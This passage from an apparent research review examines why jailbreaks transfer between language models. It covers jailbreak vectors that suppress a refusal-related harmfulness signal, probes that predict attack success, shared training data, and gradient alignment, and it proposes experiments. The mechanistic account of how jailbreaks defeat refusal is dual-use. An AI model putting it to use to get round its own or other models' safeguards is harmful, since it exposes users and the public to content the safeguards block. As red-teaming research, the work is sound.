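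The counting argument doesn't fully cover the study of suffixes, because Ball and colleagues built a separate set on each model, and a search on a more resistant model might produce stronger suffixes. But the difference in resistance alone may explain the result. In a test with 20 requests, suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Llama 3.2 itself in only 1.4% of combinations, so suffixes from Qwen would rarely work on it even if they were as good as its own. To isolate the effect of the source, one would test both sets on Qwen and see whether Llama's suffixes work better than Qwen's own.

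### One jailbreak mechanism or many

If most jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, a refusal mechanism that is similar across models could explain why many kinds of attack transfer. Otherwise, each kind may need its own explanation. The findings of two studies of the internals of individual models seem to conflict on whether most jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) report that different jailbreaks shift hidden states in similar ways. They applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's hidden states with and without the jailbreak. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. These vectors were much less similar to a vector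 for happiness and to one for an unsuccessful jailbreak that translated requests into Italian, so anisotropy is unlikely to explain their similarity to each other.

They then subtracted each vector from the hidden states during attacks that had succeeded, including attacks of other types. They repeated this after removing each vector's component along a harmfulness direction, which they calculated in much the same way as the refusal direction. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

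| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak could undo most others. In three of the models, much of this effect depended on the harmfulness signal, but in MPT hardly any of it did. The jailbreak types that lowered this signal most were not the most successful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that suppressing the signal is central in most models but is not the only mechanism. The intervention also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 16 percentage points, so some attacks on Qwen may have failed because its answers were worse in general.

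Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained probes, which are classifiers, to predict from a model's hidden state whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts with methods included in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two. On a method left out of training, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% in four of the five models, where guessing would give about 50%. In Ministral, which had little resistance to jailbreaks, it was 74% to 79%.

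Kirch and colleagues infer that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, but they accept that there might be universal features their probes could not detect.

The two results can both be true because a jailbreak vector describes the average effect of a type of attack, while a probe is used to predict which attempts of that type succeed. Two types of attack could both push hidden states away from refusal but fail for different reasons. One might fail when the model cannot decode the request, and the other when the request is especially alarming.

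Accuracy can also fall even if the same feature matters for every method. Suppose attempts with familiar methods succeed when some feature is above 5. With a new method, the feature is always between 6 and 10, and attempts succeed only when it is above 8. The probe would predict success every time, so if a quarter of the attempts succeeded, it would be right only 25% of the time, although the feature would be higher for every success than for any failure. An AUROC for each left-out method would show whether this happened.

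Neither study compares vectors or probes between models. The jailbreak vectors do show a similar pattern in several model families, so refusal plausibly has the same weak point in many models. Even then, the same text won't necessarily exploit that weak point in every model.

### Shared data and tasks

Shared training data is an obvious candidate for a common cause of similarity and transfer.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined whether overlap in data or tasks makes models more similar. The ICML 2026 version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, reports that both kinds of overlap were associated with higher similarity in many settings, from small classifiers to large language models. The evidence was clear for models that classify images or text but weaker for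 models that generate text. More similar models were also more vulnerable to attacks designed against each other, but the abstract reports this only for vision models.

This work makes a common cause plausible for chat models but doesn't establish one. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute a claim about transfer to Li and others that is stronger than what the revised abstract claims for language models. Even if data overlap clearly affected transfer, the role of geometry would remain uncertain. Shared data might make hidden states similar, which might then make attacks transfer, or it might produce both effects separately. Shared data is an alternative explanation to shared geometry only in the second case.

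To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare pairs of models with the same overlap in training data and see whether pairs with more similar embedding geometry still share more attacks. They could also vary safety data and general training data separately, by training one model on each of the four combinations of two bodies of general text and two sets of refusal examples. If gaps in refusal training drive transfer, jailbreaks should transfer more easily between models that share refusal examples than between models that share only general text.

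Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred partially between closely related models, which shared lineage could explain. But these models also had nearly the same weights, so the result doesn't show that shared data caused the transfer.

### Shared features and gradients in image models

Models trained on different examples can learn the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label in ordinary pictures but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. Because these patterns are found across the data distribution, classifiers trained on independent samples from it tend to learn similar ones. An attack that reverses such a pattern will then fool every classifier that relies on it in a similar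 way.

Classifiers could learn to classify ordinary pictures from training sets built so that only non-robust features were useful for the task. These features therefore carry real information about the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that these features are shortcuts, useful mainly within one style of training. They helped classifiers trained on labelled pictures, but were of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. This limits where shared features should lead to transfer, but attacks could still transfer between models that share shortcuts because they were trained in the same way. That could include most chat models, which learn by predicting the next token.

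Shared features are a narrower form of shared geometry. Two models that detect the same pattern will both separate inputs that contain it from inputs that don't. But if the pattern accounts for little of the variation in their hidden states, it will barely raise their CKA similarity score, so shared features could explain transfer even between models with a low score.

Another account from image models concerns gradients. As Ball and colleagues summarize it, work by Demontis and others in 2019 found that transfer depends on model complexity and on how similar the models' gradients are. A model's gradient g is the direction of change to an input that most increases the model's error, and the length of g shows how sensitive the model is. For a small change δ, the error rises by about g · δ. The strongest small attack on a source therefore points along the source's gradient. If that attack has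 length 1, it raises the target's error by

‖g_target‖ × cos(g_source, g_target)

For example, suppose one model's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and another's is (1, 0), with length 1. The cosine between them is 0.6. An attack of length 1 built on the first model raises the second model's error by 0.6, while one built on the second raises the first model's error by 3. The alignment is the same in both directions, but the first model is five times as sensitive. Gradients can thus account for one-way transfer, because transfer depends on the target's sensitivity as well as on alignment.

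Text changes by whole tokens, so the formula applies only loosely to jailbreaks. It still helps separate the explanations, because a gradient with respect to the input depends only on the function a model computes. Two models with the same outputs for all inputs have the same gradients, even if they arrange their hidden states differently. Gradient alignment is therefore a detailed form of similar behaviour, and it is an alternative to shared geometry as an explanation whenever the two lead to different predictions.

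### Similar behaviour

Gupta and colleagues proved that functionally identical models share every text attack, so identical behaviour is sufficient for transfer. It is harder to say how much similar behaviour explains transfer between real models. Transfer itself means that two models respond alike to the same jailbreak, so an explanation that counted those responses as evidence of similar behaviour would be circular. To avoid this, transfer has to be predicted from the models' responses to other inputs, such as ordinary prompts and plain harmful requests.

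Agreement on refusals also needs to be corrected for chance. Two models that each refuse 95% of harmful requests will agree on about 90.5% of them even if their failures are unrelated (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). A shared weakness would show up as both models failing on the same request more often than the 0.25% expected by chance.

Researchers could use Angell and colleagues' 20 models to test whether neighbour overlap or agreement between answers better predicts transfer among pairs from different families. They could measure how closely each pair's answers agree on the harmless prompts already used for neighbour overlap. If adding neighbour overlap to answer agreement did not improve the predictions, hidden geometry would be unnecessary for predicting transfer. Outsiders could then predict transfer for closed models too, using only the models' answers.
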